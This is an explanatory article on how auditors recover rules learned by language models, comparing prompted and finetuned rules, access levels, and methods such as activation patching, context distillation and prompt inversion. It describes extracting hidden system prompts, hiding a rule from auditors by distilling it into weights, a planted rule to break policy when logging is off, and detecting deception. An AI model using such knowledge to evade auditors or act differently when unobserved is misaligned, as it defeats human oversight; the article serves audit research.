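# Black-box and white-box auditing of rules a language model has learned

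## What an auditor of a learned rule can see

An audit of a language model is a structured attempt to find out how the model behaves, often on behalf of people who did not build it. An auditor looking for a learned rule has the narrower aim of finding a condition on the input that determines the model's answer. Suppose a model reads a description of a car and answers yes or no when asked whether to buy it, and its rule is "recommend buying if the car is used". Price, colour and horsepower then make no difference to the answer, even if the model mentions them when a customer asks for reasons.

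Two operators can each build a model that answers "yes" if a described car is used and "no" if it is new. One writes this rule into the prompt, the text a model receives before it answers, and leaves the model itself unchanged. The other never writes the rule down. She finetunes the model, training it further on thousands of car descriptions paired with the correct answers, and stops when it answers correctly. The two models may then give identical answers about every car an outsider thinks to ask about. But anyone who obtains the prompt can read the first model's rule, while the second model's rule is in its weights, the numbers that make up the model, and no text states it at run time.

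*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) finetuned models on known rules over ten fields of a car advertisement, including condition, brand, colour and price. It also finetuned models on similar rules over fields such as whether a system's logging is on, which is closer to what worries people about deployed models. "Break the policy if logging is off" has the same form as the rules about cars.

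### From the question to the answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers, called the token's embedding, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer takes in the current list at every position, computes something from it and adds the result back. The running total is called the residual stream. The intermediate numbers the model computes for an input are called activations. They change from input to input, whereas the weights stay the same until someone trains the model again.

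At the end of the stack the model computes a logit, a raw score, for every token it could write next. For a yes/no question one difference carries most of the information:

Δ(x) = logit of "yes" − logit of "no", for input x.

Δ is the model's logit for "yes" minus its logit for "no". If Δ is positive, "yes" is the more probable answer. The ratio of the two probabilities is e to the power Δ, so when Δ is 2, "yes" is about 7.4 times as probable as "no". An auditor who sees only the answer learns the sign of Δ, while one who sees the logits also learns its size. If a higher price lowers Δ from 6 to 0.5, the answer is still "yes", but the auditor who sees the logits can tell that the price had an effect.

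A gradient measures how fast Δ changes when some other number changes slightly. Training uses gradients with respect to the weights, to work out which way to move them. Auditors use gradients with respect to the input embeddings. A large gradient at the token "used" and a tiny one at "black" suggest that condition drives the answer and colour does not. (Only suggest: a gradient describes a small nudge, and replacing one word with another is a large step.)

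Finetuning is further training on a narrower set of examples, and it changes the weights. A common cheap form, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, freezes each original weight matrix W and learns a small correction to it:

W′ = W + (α/r)·BA

Here B and A are thin matrices, r is their shared inner dimension (the rank), and α is a scaling constant. If W has 2,000 rows and columns, it holds four million numbers; at rank 8, B and A together hold 32,000. Zhong and colleagues used rank 8 and corrected only two kinds of matrix, both in the attention layers, which move information between token positions. Everything finetuning added to the car buyer is therefore in a few thin matrices. An auditor who receives those matrices separately can inspect them directly. If the operator has already merged them into W, the auditor needs the old W to recover them.

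Nobody knows which rules an ordinary deployed model has learned, so nobody can check an auditor's report that the rule is "yes if used". Researchers therefore train a known rule into a model and check what each auditing method recovers. Such a test model, called a "model organism", is less realistic than a deployed one. Failure to recover an easy planted rule is strong evidence against a method, but success is much weaker evidence that the method can find rules nobody planted.

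### Levels of access

The usual names for what an auditor may see come from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024). The paper took black-, grey- and white-box from security and software testing, and introduced "de facto white-box" and "outside-the-box".

| Level | What the auditor gets | What the auditor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Free choice of inputs, and the outputs | Run test sets, write attacks by hand, search for failures by trial |
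| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as output probabilities | Let the probabilities guide the search |
| De facto white-box | Any computation on the internals through an interface, but no copy of the weights | Use gradients, interpretability tools and finetuning |
| White-box | Weights, activations, gradients and finetuning | The same, and copy the weights |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documentation, deployment details, results of internal tests | Examine the data and the training method, choose better tests |

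An auditor can have outside-the-box access, such as access to training data, without white-box access, or the reverse. For a learned rule, outside-the-box access may be more useful than the gradients. The finetuned car buyer's training data consists of thousands of cars, each labelled with the right answer, and an auditor could probably find the pattern in an afternoon with a spreadsheet.

Grey-box is the loosest of these terms. Casper and colleagues count some inner activations as grey-box information, but their summary of techniques lists interpretability, the study of a model's internal states, only under the white-box levels. They do acknowledge that grey-box access comes in many degrees. Later papers draw the boundaries differently. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026), which presents a method for finding poisoned tasks in finetuned models, calls its auditor black-box even though the auditor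 receives next-token probabilities and can query the model as it was before finetuning. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) allows a black-box evaluator to see the chain of thought, the text a model writes while working towards an answer, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists the same text under model internals, with activations and gradients.

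One of these disagreements, over what "grey-box" means, affects how the two car buyers can be audited. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a grey-box investigator is typically a company that deploys somebody else's model. It has the logs and the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) but no weights. This investigator can find the prompted model's rule by reading the system prompt, but the finetuned model's system prompt contains nothing about used cars. An auditor who can see output probabilities but not the prompt is also called "grey-box", despite being in nearly the opposite position. An audit report therefore has to list what the auditor had access to.

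Outside auditors have mostly had close to black-box access. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol through an interface and could also see the raw chain of thought and OpenAI's written answers to a questionnaire. Outside auditors also have little time, which limits how many questions they can ask and follow up. Charnock and colleagues note that two outside evaluators had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

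Access widened in the autumn of 2026, though unevenly. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a METR team has begun to receive "employee-like access". A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced work with four outside assessors. The list of what they may see, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, includes model checkpoints, source code and training data, depending on what each evaluation needs. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI can withhold information from one of the assessors, Apollo Research, and chooses which OpenAI staff Apollo may talk to. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the scheme but said it fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had pledged.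 An auditor looking for a learned rule cannot tell from a phrase like "deep access" whether they will be able to compute a gradient or examine the earlier checkpoint.

### Is black-box access insufficient?

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is insufficient for rigorous AI audits. They argue that the space of possible inputs is far too large to cover, so auditors guess which inputs are relevant, and those guesses shape the findings. Black-box access also hides which component produced an answer. Their example is a filter wrapped around the model, but a hidden system prompt has the same effect. A model's explanations of its own decisions tend not to match its actual reasoning. A finite set of queries can show that a failure exists, but not that there are none.

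An auditor may worry that a model adjusts its answers to a user's politics. If no classifier could tell from the model's internal states whether the user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, that would be better evidence against the worry than any number of sample conversations. Similarly, a model whose activations contain no information about whether a car is used or new cannot be basing its decision on the car's condition. But finding that information would not show that the model uses it, because a model may represent the car's condition and ignore it.

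While lobbying on a draft of the EU's AI Act in 2021, Google argued that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code, such as input/output auditing. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. But their case for white-box access relies heavily on attacks, meaning inputs built to make a model fail, and finding a failure is different from stating the rule behind a model's ordinary answers. They also say white-box and outside-the-box access are necessary but not sufficient for rigour.

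Their thesis still needs testing, and for learned rules the early evidence is mixed. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) supports it, because changing a model's internal states often revealed substantial bias where input-output tests had shown little. *Activation Oracles* (2025) gives it weaker support. Its method, which trains one language model to answer questions about another's activations, equalled or beat the best black-box technique on two of three tasks, but plain prompting won on the third. Comparisons like these are also open to what Zhong and colleagues call the elicitation confounder, the error of crediting a white-box tool with a finding that prompting alone would have produced.

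### What the auditor claims to have found

"The model's rule is: yes if used" can mean several things, and they need different evidence.

A recovered rule may be a claim about how the model will answer on new inputs, such as a car it has not yet been shown. The natural score for such a claim is held-out accuracy, the share of the model's answers on new inputs that the rule predicts correctly, although a rule can score well for bad reasons.

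An auditor may claim that certain inputs drive the answer, for example that only condition matters out of ten fields. Zhong and colleagues score such claims with field F1, which combines the share of named fields that are correct with the share of correct fields that the auditor named. If the auditor names condition and price when only condition matters, half the named fields are correct and none are missed, so the F1 is 67%.

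An auditor's F1 for naming the right fields can differ widely from its accuracy in predicting the model's answers. Suppose the true rule is "yes if the price is below $40,000", the auditor reports "below $20,000", and prices are spread evenly from $5,000 to $100,000. The auditor names the right field, so its F1 is 100%, but it mispredicts the answer for about 21% of cars. Now suppose the true rule is "yes if the car is used", in a market where almost every used car costs less than $30,000 and almost every new one costs more. An auditor that reports "yes if the price is below $30,000" predicts the answers almost perfectly, but its F1 is zero because it names the wrong field.

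The claim may also be about the internal computation, for instance that the model writes "used" into the residual stream at some middle layer and that later layers convert it into a higher logit for "yes". To test this, the auditor overwrites the internal state with the one a new car would have produced and checks whether the answer flips. Accurately predicting the model's answers does not establish such a claim. Zhong and colleagues planted their rules as decision trees, which are branching sequences of tests on the fields, but they explicitly do not claim that the finetuned models store them as trees.

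An auditor's level of access does not by itself determine whether a claim is about the model's inputs or its computation. A black-box auditor can get good evidence about which inputs matter by changing only the word "used" to "new" in a prompt. A white-box auditor who computes gradients at the input tokens also learns about inputs, but still knows little about how the model gets from input to output. Only claims about the computation strictly require access to the internals, because two different computations can return the same answer to every possible question.

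### Two rules, one transcript

A transcript records an auditor's questions and the answers. Here is a short one, with two candidate rules and two cars the auditor has not tried.

| Car | Model's answer | "Yes if used" | "Yes if under $30,000" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used Toyota, $9,000 | yes | yes | yes |
| Used BMW, $24,000 | yes | yes | yes |
| New Toyota, $38,000 | no | no | no |
| New BMW, $71,000 | no | no | no |
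| Used BMW, $52,000 | not asked | yes | no |
| New Toyota, $21,000 | not asked | no | yes |

Both rules fit all four answers, but an auditor who has thought of both can easily separate them with one more question about either of the last two cars. A rival rule that the auditor hasn't thought of is harder to detect. For example, the model's real rule might be "yes if used, unless it is a white BMW". If condition, colour and brand each take two equally likely values, independently of one another, the simple rule and the real one disagree on one car in eight. A random sample of ten cars will include no such car about 26% of the time, and the auditor will then report "yes if used" without having seen an answer that contradicts it. If the exception covers one car in a thousand, even a thousand random questions will include no such car 37% of the time.

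A transcript can mislead an auditor about the learned rule, and the simplest reason is that the auditor asked too few questions. The auditor's wording, worked examples or opening words written for the model's reply may also produce answers that have little to do with what the model learned. If the transcript includes the model's stated reasons, they may point to the wrong field.

Moving a rule from the prompt into the weights affects each auditor differently. A black-box auditor may notice no change, while an investigator with access to the system prompt can no longer read the rule there. The effect on a white-box auditor is less obvious. When the rule is in the prompt, the model processes the rule's words, and a white-box tool can succeed by picking them up. Zhong and colleagues give this as a reason for training their rules into the weights. After finetuning, the rule is present only as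 slight changes to the weights.

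## Finding out whether the rule is in the prompt or in the weights

The prompted car buyer has to get its rule from a sentence in the prompt every time it answers, while the finetuned one processes only the car description, using slightly altered weights. Most ways of telling the two apart rely on the auditor being able to delete the rule's sentence from the prompt, which isn't possible when the rule is in the weights.

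### How a model follows a rule in its prompt

In the usual kind of language model, the rule's words can reach the answer only through the attention layers. Leaving out some detail, an attention layer adds this to the residual stream at position i:

attention output at i = Σ a(i, s) · v(s), summed over every position s that the model can see from i

Here v(s) is the information that position s passes on, and a(i, s) is the weight that position i gives it. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination*, separated the terms that come from the rule's words from all the others. They changed what the rule required, left the rest of the prompt alone, and recorded how the residual stream shifted. When they added that shift to a run whose prompt contained the changed rule, the model went back to following the original rule in 98%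 of cases, averaged over three models. Shifts from text with no rule had this effect in only 8% of cases, and shifts from a mismatched rule in 15%.

They also found that a model can represent a rule internally and still break it. The model follows the rule only if the rule's contributions are large enough at the token where the decision is made and don't cancel out.

Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026), in *Test, then Route*, studied how a model applies a conditional rule it has learned. Their main rule was "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat". The prompt gave the rule, eight worked examples and a new number, and the model answered with one word. To answer correctly, the model must test whether the number is greater than 5 and then route the result to the right word.

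In ordinary runs nobody can tell these steps apart, because "true" always goes with "dog". Thavarasa and Sukumar therefore wrote prompts in which the two answers were swapped, and used activation patching. They ran the model on a base prompt and on a second prompt, the donor. They copied the donor's residual stream at one layer, at the last token position, into the base run, and checked whether the answer changed. With the standard rule and the number 7 as the base, whose answer is "dog", the donors work like this:

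| Donor prompt | Condition in the donor | Donor's own answer | Base answer becomes, if the layer holds the condition | Base answer becomes, if the layer holds the answer word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard rule, number 3 | false | cat | cat | cat |
| Swapped rule, number 7 | true | cat | dog | cat |
| Swapped rule, number 3 | false | dog | cat | dog |

In Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google with 34 layers, the patched answers followed the condition at layers 20 to 22. Copying from the swapped rule with a true condition never changed the answer, while copying from the swapped rule with a false condition changed it 97–100% of the time. At layer 23 the pattern reversed, and the answer changed 99% of the time with a true condition and 0% with a false one. The model seems to work out the condition at the number, around layers 14 and 15, and only later move the result to the last position.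 The separation met criteria fixed in advance in 17 of 18 combinations of three models and six languages. It also appeared when the answers were "block" and "allow", which is closer to the rules that operators write, but this was tested in only one model and one language.

The routing step, by contrast, looked specific to the answer words. Thavarasa and Sukumar trained a direction in the residual stream that switched "dog" and "cat" perfectly on new items, but it switched at most 1.3% of items under a rule whose answers were "fox" and "owl". In Gemma-3-4B, the direction also worked on Tamil and Chinese prompts, as long as the answers were still "dog" and "cat". They found no general-purpose router. An auditor who wants to monitor a prompted rule would probably do better to look for the condition the rule tests than for the action, since a tool built on the action may fail when the operator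 changes "refuse" to "decline".

The experiment used three small models following an artificial rule, with a single run for each combination. It did not include the patch that would settle whether the middle layers represent the truth of the condition or some trace of the number. The prompts both stated the rule and gave examples of it, so the experiment does not separate the effects of instructions and examples. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) did separate them, and found that they engage some of the same internal mechanisms. When one prompt worked worse than another, the model had often activated the relevant attention heads less strongly.

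### How a model follows a rule in its weights

A finetuned car buyer has no rule text in its prompt, so the attention sum has no terms from a rule. The rule's effect comes through the ordinary terms. With a low-rank correction, a weight matrix that used to turn an internal state h into Wh now gives

W′h = Wh + (α/r) · B(Ah)

At rank 8, A reduces h to eight numbers, and B maps them back to the full width of the layer. This happens at every token position, in every corrected matrix, on every input. On a car description, the correction might make a later position attend more to "used", or change what the position of "used" passes on, so that Δ, the logit gap between "yes" and "no", rises. On a soup recipe, the same matrices do the same multiplication, ideally with little effect on the output. An auditor cannot identify any token as the rule, and instead has to look for it among unlabelled matrices,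 directions and changed activations.

Weight changes can also be much more local than this. In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Skianis and Likas (2026) gave frontier models such as Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra the weights of a much smaller model and sixteen examples of a task, and let them overwrite weights directly. The tasks were word mappings such as country to capital. Fable 5.1 typically changed 8,512 of the smaller model's 494 million parameters. Many of the updates added a few hidden units that fire when the input has the expected format and then push the output towards the task. It is unknown whether ordinary finetuning stores a car rule this locally.

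Thavarasa and Sukumar roughly compared their prompted rule with a skill the model acquired in pretraining, completing "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". None of the ten attention heads most involved in that skill was in the layers that tested the prompted condition, but three of the ten were also among the heads that routed the answer. This fits the idea that a model builds the test on the spot and reuses general-purpose components for the output. Thavarasa and Sukumar call the comparison suggestive, partly because heads of that kind sit in late layers anyway.

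### Reciting a rule without following it

Saka (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?*, tested whether training a model on the sentence that states a rule puts the rule into the weights. The experiment used hidden rules over triples of whole numbers. Each game had one true rule out of 24, which a questioning procedure first identified. Saka then wrote the rule into the model in one of two ways and tested the model on new triples, with no rule in the prompt.

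In the first version, Saka trained Qwen3-8B for 20 passes on the sentence that states the rule. In the second, he put the rule in the prompt, had the model label new triples, and then trained the model to give the same labels without the prompt. The score is AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a random case that satisfies the rule higher than a random one that doesn't, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

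| What Saka trained on | Games | Before training | Rule in the prompt | After training, no prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rule's wording | 30 | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| The model's own labels, late layers only | 20 | 0.59 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| The model's own labels, low-rank adapter | 100 | 0.54 | 0.84 | 0.83 |

After training on the rule's wording, the model recited the rule perfectly but classified new triples at chance. Adding the evidence that had led to the rule did not help. Training on its own labels brought the model to about the level it reached with the rule in the prompt, and a second model, Qwen3.5-9B, gave the same result. When Saka used the correct labels instead, an adapter trained at a higher learning rate reached 0.995, well above the prompted model.

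Saka describes the two kinds of training as differing only in their objective, but they also used different optimisers, which makes the comparison less clean. The training on wording used plain gradient steps, while the training on labels used Adam, a more elaborate optimiser. Repeating one sentence twenty times is also a crude way to teach a rule. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) found that finetuning generalised better when the training data also contained inferences the model had drawn from the material in context. A model trained on the rule together with its consequences for particular triples might do better than Saka's did.

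Even so, one clear case is enough to show that stating a rule and following it don't always go together. A model that recites "yes if used" when an auditor asks about its policy may not apply it to a single car. Likewise, finding the sentence in the training data does not show that the model follows it. The opposite case matters at least as much for an audit. The finetuned car buyer learned its rule from labelled cars and never saw it in words, so its failure to state the rule is no evidence that it has none.

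### Moving a prompt's effect into the weights

Training on the model's own prompted answers has a name, context distillation. A teacher, the model with the prompt, produces answers, and a student, the same model or another one without the prompt, learns to match them. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) describes a version in which the student writes the replies itself during training. For a prompt c and an input x, the student writes a reply y without seeing c, and training reduces

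Σ D( student's next-token probabilities given x and y so far , teacher's given c, x and y so far )

where the sum runs over the tokens of the reply and D measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Training on the student's own replies means that it practises on the situations it will actually get itself into.

An operator can therefore start with a rule in the prompt, distil it into the weights, and delete the prompt. An auditor who was relying on the system prompt then has nothing to read. Distillation sometimes leaves traces, though. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) finetuned two models on deceptive answers that prompted models had produced, leaving out the system prompt. The reasoning in those answers often still cited the system prompt as the grounds for deceiving, so the researchers had another model rewrite those references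 before training. A less careful operator might leave them in, and if the finetuned model then cited instructions it hadn't been given, that would be a useful clue.

Skianis and Likas compared a model given sixteen examples in its prompt with models finetuned on the same examples. The prompted model averaged 89.3% accuracy over six word tasks, while four kinds of gradient training, including context distillation and a low-rank adapter, reached 86.5–88.2%. The finetuned models gave the same output as the prompted one on 81–83% of test items, and training and prompting shifted the final internal state in similar directions. An auditor using these measures would struggle to tell whether a behaviour came from the prompt or the weights.

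The three methods gave different results when the researchers reworded the question. In a question-and-answer format, the prompted model still got 89% right, while the model with a small gradient-trained update got 48% and the model edited by Fable 5.1 got 13%. Much of the difference probably comes from training on a single format. When the researchers told the editing model that its edits would be scored on four wordings, and showed it all four, the average score across them rose from 32% to 78%. To guard against this problem, Zhong and colleagues trained models on their car and policy rules with 100,000 examples in about 1,000 sentence templates, then tested them in a format the training had not used.

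*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* gave pretrained models the same new information either in the prompt or through finetuning, and found that the prompted models could generalise more flexibly overall. Exceptions included some cases where finetuned models reversed a relation they had seen in only one direction. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that some earlier comparisons were flawed because they finetuned small models and prompted large ones, and proposes artificial formal languages as a more neutral test.

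The amount of data matters too. According to the theory in *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026), if all the examples fit into the prompt and the model retains them, finetuning can add only as much as the model was failing to extract from its prompt. The theory guarantees that finetuning will do better than prompting only if there are more examples than the prompt can hold. An operator with 100,000 labelled cars may well have too many to fit, and then the finetuned rule could be more precise than any rule the prompted model would infer from the examples that do fit.

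Models can give similar answers and still differ internally. *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems* (2026) compares six specialised versions of a model made by prompting with six made by finetuning. Finetuning moved their internal representations 1.4 to 6.8 times further apart than prompting did, and the difference grew in deeper layers. Finetuned models might therefore have quite different activations from the prompted models on which a white-box tool was adjusted.

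### What each auditor can find

| What the auditor has | If the rule is in the prompt | If the rule is in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | Can infer a rule that predicts the answers, and may coax out the prompt. Where the rule is stays uncertain. | Can infer the rule in the same way. There is no rule text to coax out, and failing to get any proves little. |
| Answers and the full prompt | Can read the rule, and can edit it to check that the model follows it. | Can see that no text states the rule. Whether finetuning added it or the model always had it stays hidden. |
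| Weights, without the deployer's prompt | Will usually find that the behaviour is missing. The rule's wording stays hidden. | Can reproduce the behaviour and study it from inside. Which part of the weights finetuning changed stays hidden. |
| Weights, and the base model or the training data | Can show that finetuning did not add the rule. Its wording still stays hidden. | Can isolate what changed, or read the labelled examples. Still has to work out which rule they amount to. |

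When a rule is in the system prompt, an auditor with only the weights can be worse off than one with the prompt. If an operator hands over the model file but withholds the system prompt, the auditor can compute every gradient in the network and never find the rule. Access to the weights helps with a prompted rule only if the auditor also gets the deployed prompt, or activations recorded while the deployed system runs.

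### Recovering a prompt the auditor cannot see

An auditor who cannot see the system prompt may be able to recover some of it. The simplest way is to ask the model for it. *PTP* (2026), in its survey of earlier work, reports that even simple text-based attacks can get deployed models to reveal hidden system prompts. Other methods train a separate model to infer the prompt from outputs. These methods can combine many outputs to recover a system prompt, because the model uses the same one for every reply. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) contrasts this with recovering a single user's message, where the attacker may see only one output.

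Text outputs usually paraphrase a rule rather than reproduce its exact words. A paraphrase is enough for "recommend buying if the car is used", but a paraphrase of "recommend buying below $31,500" might lose the price, which is the only part that matters.

Output probabilities carry more information. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and Morris, 2025) describes a method for recovering prompts from the next-token probabilities over several steps of a reply. A model computes the probabilities for every token in its large vocabulary from a much smaller internal state, so they compress well. The method recovered the exact prompt 2 to 3.5 times as often as earlier ones, and in one case raised the rate from 17% to 60%. It also did well on system messages, which are harder to recover.

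An auditor with access to activations can in principle recover the prompt exactly. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that different prompts almost surely produce different internal states. Its method rebuilds the text one token at a time, trying candidates for each token until the resulting state matches the observed one. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) says the remaining difficulty is computing the answer efficiently, since exactly one input is correct. An operator who shares activations from the live system, with the system prompt as part of the input, has in effect shared the system prompt.

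Recovery from outputs can also mislead an auditor when the rule is in the weights. A method trained to guess which prompt would explain a model's answers will probably produce a guess for any model. Given a car-buying model finetuned to always prefer used cars, it might return "You recommend used cars", a prompt that nobody wrote. The auditor would then know the rule but wrongly conclude that it came from the prompt. Recovery from activations should not have this problem, because it can check every candidate token against the observed state.

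### Tests that separate the two

An auditor can start with the simplest test, which is to ask the same questions in a fresh session. If the answers change, the rule came from earlier in the conversation, perhaps from a customer saying that she never buys new. If they stay the same, the rule may be in the system prompt, in the weights, or in a memory feature that carries notes between sessions. To rule out the memory feature, the auditor should also use a new account.

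Next, the auditor deletes the rule text or, better, changes it, for example by replacing "used" with "new". If the answers then reverse for every car, the model is following the text, since such a complete reversal would rarely happen by accident. Deletion is a weaker test because the auditor can predict only that something will change.

Changing the prompt can mislead an auditor whether the behaviour disappears or persists. Deleting a sentence also changes the prompt's format, and the edited models of Skianis and Likas show that a behaviour in the weights can depend heavily on format. An auditor might therefore delete the system prompt, see the behaviour disappear, and wrongly conclude that the prompt contained the rule. Replacing the deleted text with a neutral sentence of similar length partly guards against this mistake. If the behaviour persists, the reason may be that finetuning has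 made the model worse at following prompts in general. One of Saka's stronger adapters learned its own rule almost perfectly, but the model's score for following a different rule, given in the prompt, dropped from 0.77 to 0.59. The auditor should therefore also put an unrelated rule in the prompt and see whether the model obeys it.

The third test is to run the weights without the deployer's prompt. An auditor who holds the weights knows exactly what text goes in, whereas one working through an interface may not know whether the provider adds its own instructions. If the behaviour persists, the weights are sufficient for it. If it disappears, the prompt was necessary, but it may contain only a phrase that triggers a rule in the weights, not the rule itself. The result can also depend on the prompt's format, so an auditor who tests only one format could reach the wrong conclusion. In another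 experiment, Saka trained Qwen3.8-27B on 100 facts in a plain question-and-answer layout. The model recalled 78% of them when he rephrased the question in that layout, and 30% when he asked through the chat format in which people normally use the model.

Comparing with the base model is the fourth test, and methods for doing it in detail go well beyond looking at answers. A model may prefer used cars simply because its original training text recommended them. To separate this from the prompt and from the finetuning, the auditor can run both models with and without the deployer's prompt, and compute the average Δ for used cars minus the average Δ for otherwise identical new ones. Here are invented figures for an operator who finetuned the rule in and also left it in the prompt:

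| | Base model | Finetuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Without the prompt | 0.3 | 5.8 |
| With the prompt | 5.5 | 6.1 |

If the auditor had tested only the deployed model, deleting the prompt would have lowered the gap from 6.1 to 5.8, and the prompt would have looked irrelevant. The base model's column shows that the prompt alone can produce the rule. The weights can too, so removing either source leaves the rule in place. The comparison can mislead if the auditor uses the wrong base model. An earlier checkpoint may differ from the deployed model by several rounds of training, in which case the difference in the gap cannot be attributed to the round under audit.

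If the adapter is still separate, the auditor can also scale it down, replacing the full correction with a fraction λ of it:

W(λ) = W + λ · (α/r) · BA

Scaling the adapter by λ gives the finetuned model at λ = 1 and the base model at λ = 0. If the gap between used and new cars shrinks as λ falls, the adapter contains the rule, or at least something the rule depends on. The auditor should track the size of Δ as well as the answers, because scaling also weakens everything else in the adapter, possibly including the habit of answering in a single word. Nobody trained or deployed the models between λ = 0 and λ = 1, so odd behaviour at those values may not reflect how the base or finetuned model behaves.

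### Why a prompted rule is a poor test of a white-box tool

Putting a rule in the prompt is an easy way to make test cases for a white-box tool, but Zhong and colleagues warn that the tool may simply recover the text of the rule. The activations determine the whole prompt, so a tool that turns them into words could in principle reproduce "recommend buying if the car is used" without finding anything about how the model decides.

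*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) tested tools of this kind, in which one model describes another's activations, by giving the describing model the original input text instead of the activations. On some tasks, the describing model did not need the activations. Without this comparison, the tool's success on those tasks would have seemed to come from looking inside the model.

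Research on detecting deception has run into the same problem. Researchers often make a model lie by telling it to, and often use a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations, to detect the lie. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) found that one kind of probe detected that the model had been given deceptive instructions, whether or not it then managed to deceive. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) found that probes trained on spontaneous lies, which nobody had asked for, recognised instructed lies almost perfectly. Probes trained on instructed lies did less well on spontaneous ones, and did no better than chance when the task was to tell fabrication from omission. This is indirect evidence about rules in the weights, because spontaneous lies are not the same as lies a model has been finetuned to tell. *Did you lie?* (2026) evaluates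 detectors both on models told to lie and on 13 models finetuned to hide a behaviour.

There is also evidence of the opposite failure, in which a detector receives the rule but doesn't use it. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, audited tools that check whether a case breaks a written rule, such as a requirement to delete personal data within ninety days. Some were guard models, which are separate language models trained to flag violations. Another was their own probe, which scores each new case along the direction from the average activations for compliant cases to the average for violating ones.

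| What the probe's input contained | Mean AUROC over 20 domains |
|---|---|
| Correct rule and the case | 0.952 |
| The case alone | 0.955 |
| A rule from a different domain and the case | 0.955 |
| The rule alone | 0.563 |

Deleting the rule from the prompt did not lower the score. This alone doesn't prove much, because a word-counting classifier that never saw the rule also scored 0.931 on this dataset. When the description of a case already sounds like a violation, the verdict can be guessed without the rule. A further test therefore used 200 sets of two rules and two cases. For example, a set could pair the rules "keep data for at most 90 days" and "keep data for at least 90 days" with one company that kept data for 400 days and another that kept it for 30. Each rule and each case appears once with a violation and once without, so neither alone predicts the verdict.

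On these sets the paper's probe scored between 0.50 and 0.54 in three models, and the guard models tested did about as badly, including Latent Policy Guard, which is designed to take the operator's policy into account. In a separate test, this guard correctly cited the position of the governing clause 91–95% of the time, but swapping that clause for one that permitted the conduct changed its verdict in only 7.1% of cases. It could identify the governing clause without basing its verdict on it, much as Saka's model could recite a rule without applying it. An ordinary language model that reasoned step by step scored highest, at 0.849 on a sample of 40 sets. The same model scored 0.507 when it had to answer in a single token.

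Differences in setting could explain the apparent conflict with Thavarasa and Sukumar, who found the tested condition plainly readable in the middle layers. Their model was about to give an answer that depended on the rule, and they looked at layers they had located by intervention. The compliance probe reads a model at the end of a case description, where the model may not yet have compared the case with the rule. Numeric comparisons in regulatory language are also harder than checking whether 7 is more than 5.

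A tool can therefore score high on prompted rules by copying the rule's text or by ignoring it. One control is to swap the rule while keeping the case fixed, which shows whether the tool ignores the rule. Another is to give a competing method the text without the activations, which shows how well a method can do by reading alone. Neither control shows that the tool would find a rule in the weights, where there is no text to copy or swap.

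## Inferring the rule from questions and answers

When no text states the rule, a black-box auditor has to infer it from the model's answers. The best measurements of how well this works come from Pando, the benchmark for which Zhong and colleagues trained their car-buying models.

### How Pando works

Pando contains 720 finetuned copies of Gemma-2-2B-instruct, a small open model from Google. Each copy makes one kind of yes/no decision about cases described by ten named fields, five binary and five numeric.

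| Decision | Two-valued fields | Numeric fields |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the car? | Brand, colour, drivetrain, interior, condition | Year, horsepower, miles per gallon, seats, price |
| Watch the film? | Genre, language, rating, release format, colour or black-and-white | Release year, running time, budget, box office, cast size |
| Policy violation? | Deployment phase, user authorisation, tool access, oversight level, logging | Conversation turn, minutes since last request, user trust score, request complexity, estimated risk |

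The models answer only "yes" or "no", sometimes with a short reason, so the ones in the last row don't violate anything.

Each model's rule is a randomly drawn decision tree. A tree of depth 1 tests one field, while a tree of depth 4 tests four fields in turn and ends in sixteen leaves, each with an answer. Every path tests each of the tree's fields once, though the order may differ between branches. Zhong and colleagues set numeric thresholds near the median, so that each test splits the cases roughly in half, and kept only trees that give "yes" for between 40% and 60% of cases.

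The balance requirement makes some of these rules harder to spot than they sound. If a depth-2 tree tests condition and brand, each leaf covers a quarter of the cars, so exactly two leaves must be "yes". The only such rules that need both fields are "yes for used Toyotas and new BMWs" and its opposite. With either rule, an auditor who looks at only condition or only brand sees no pattern.

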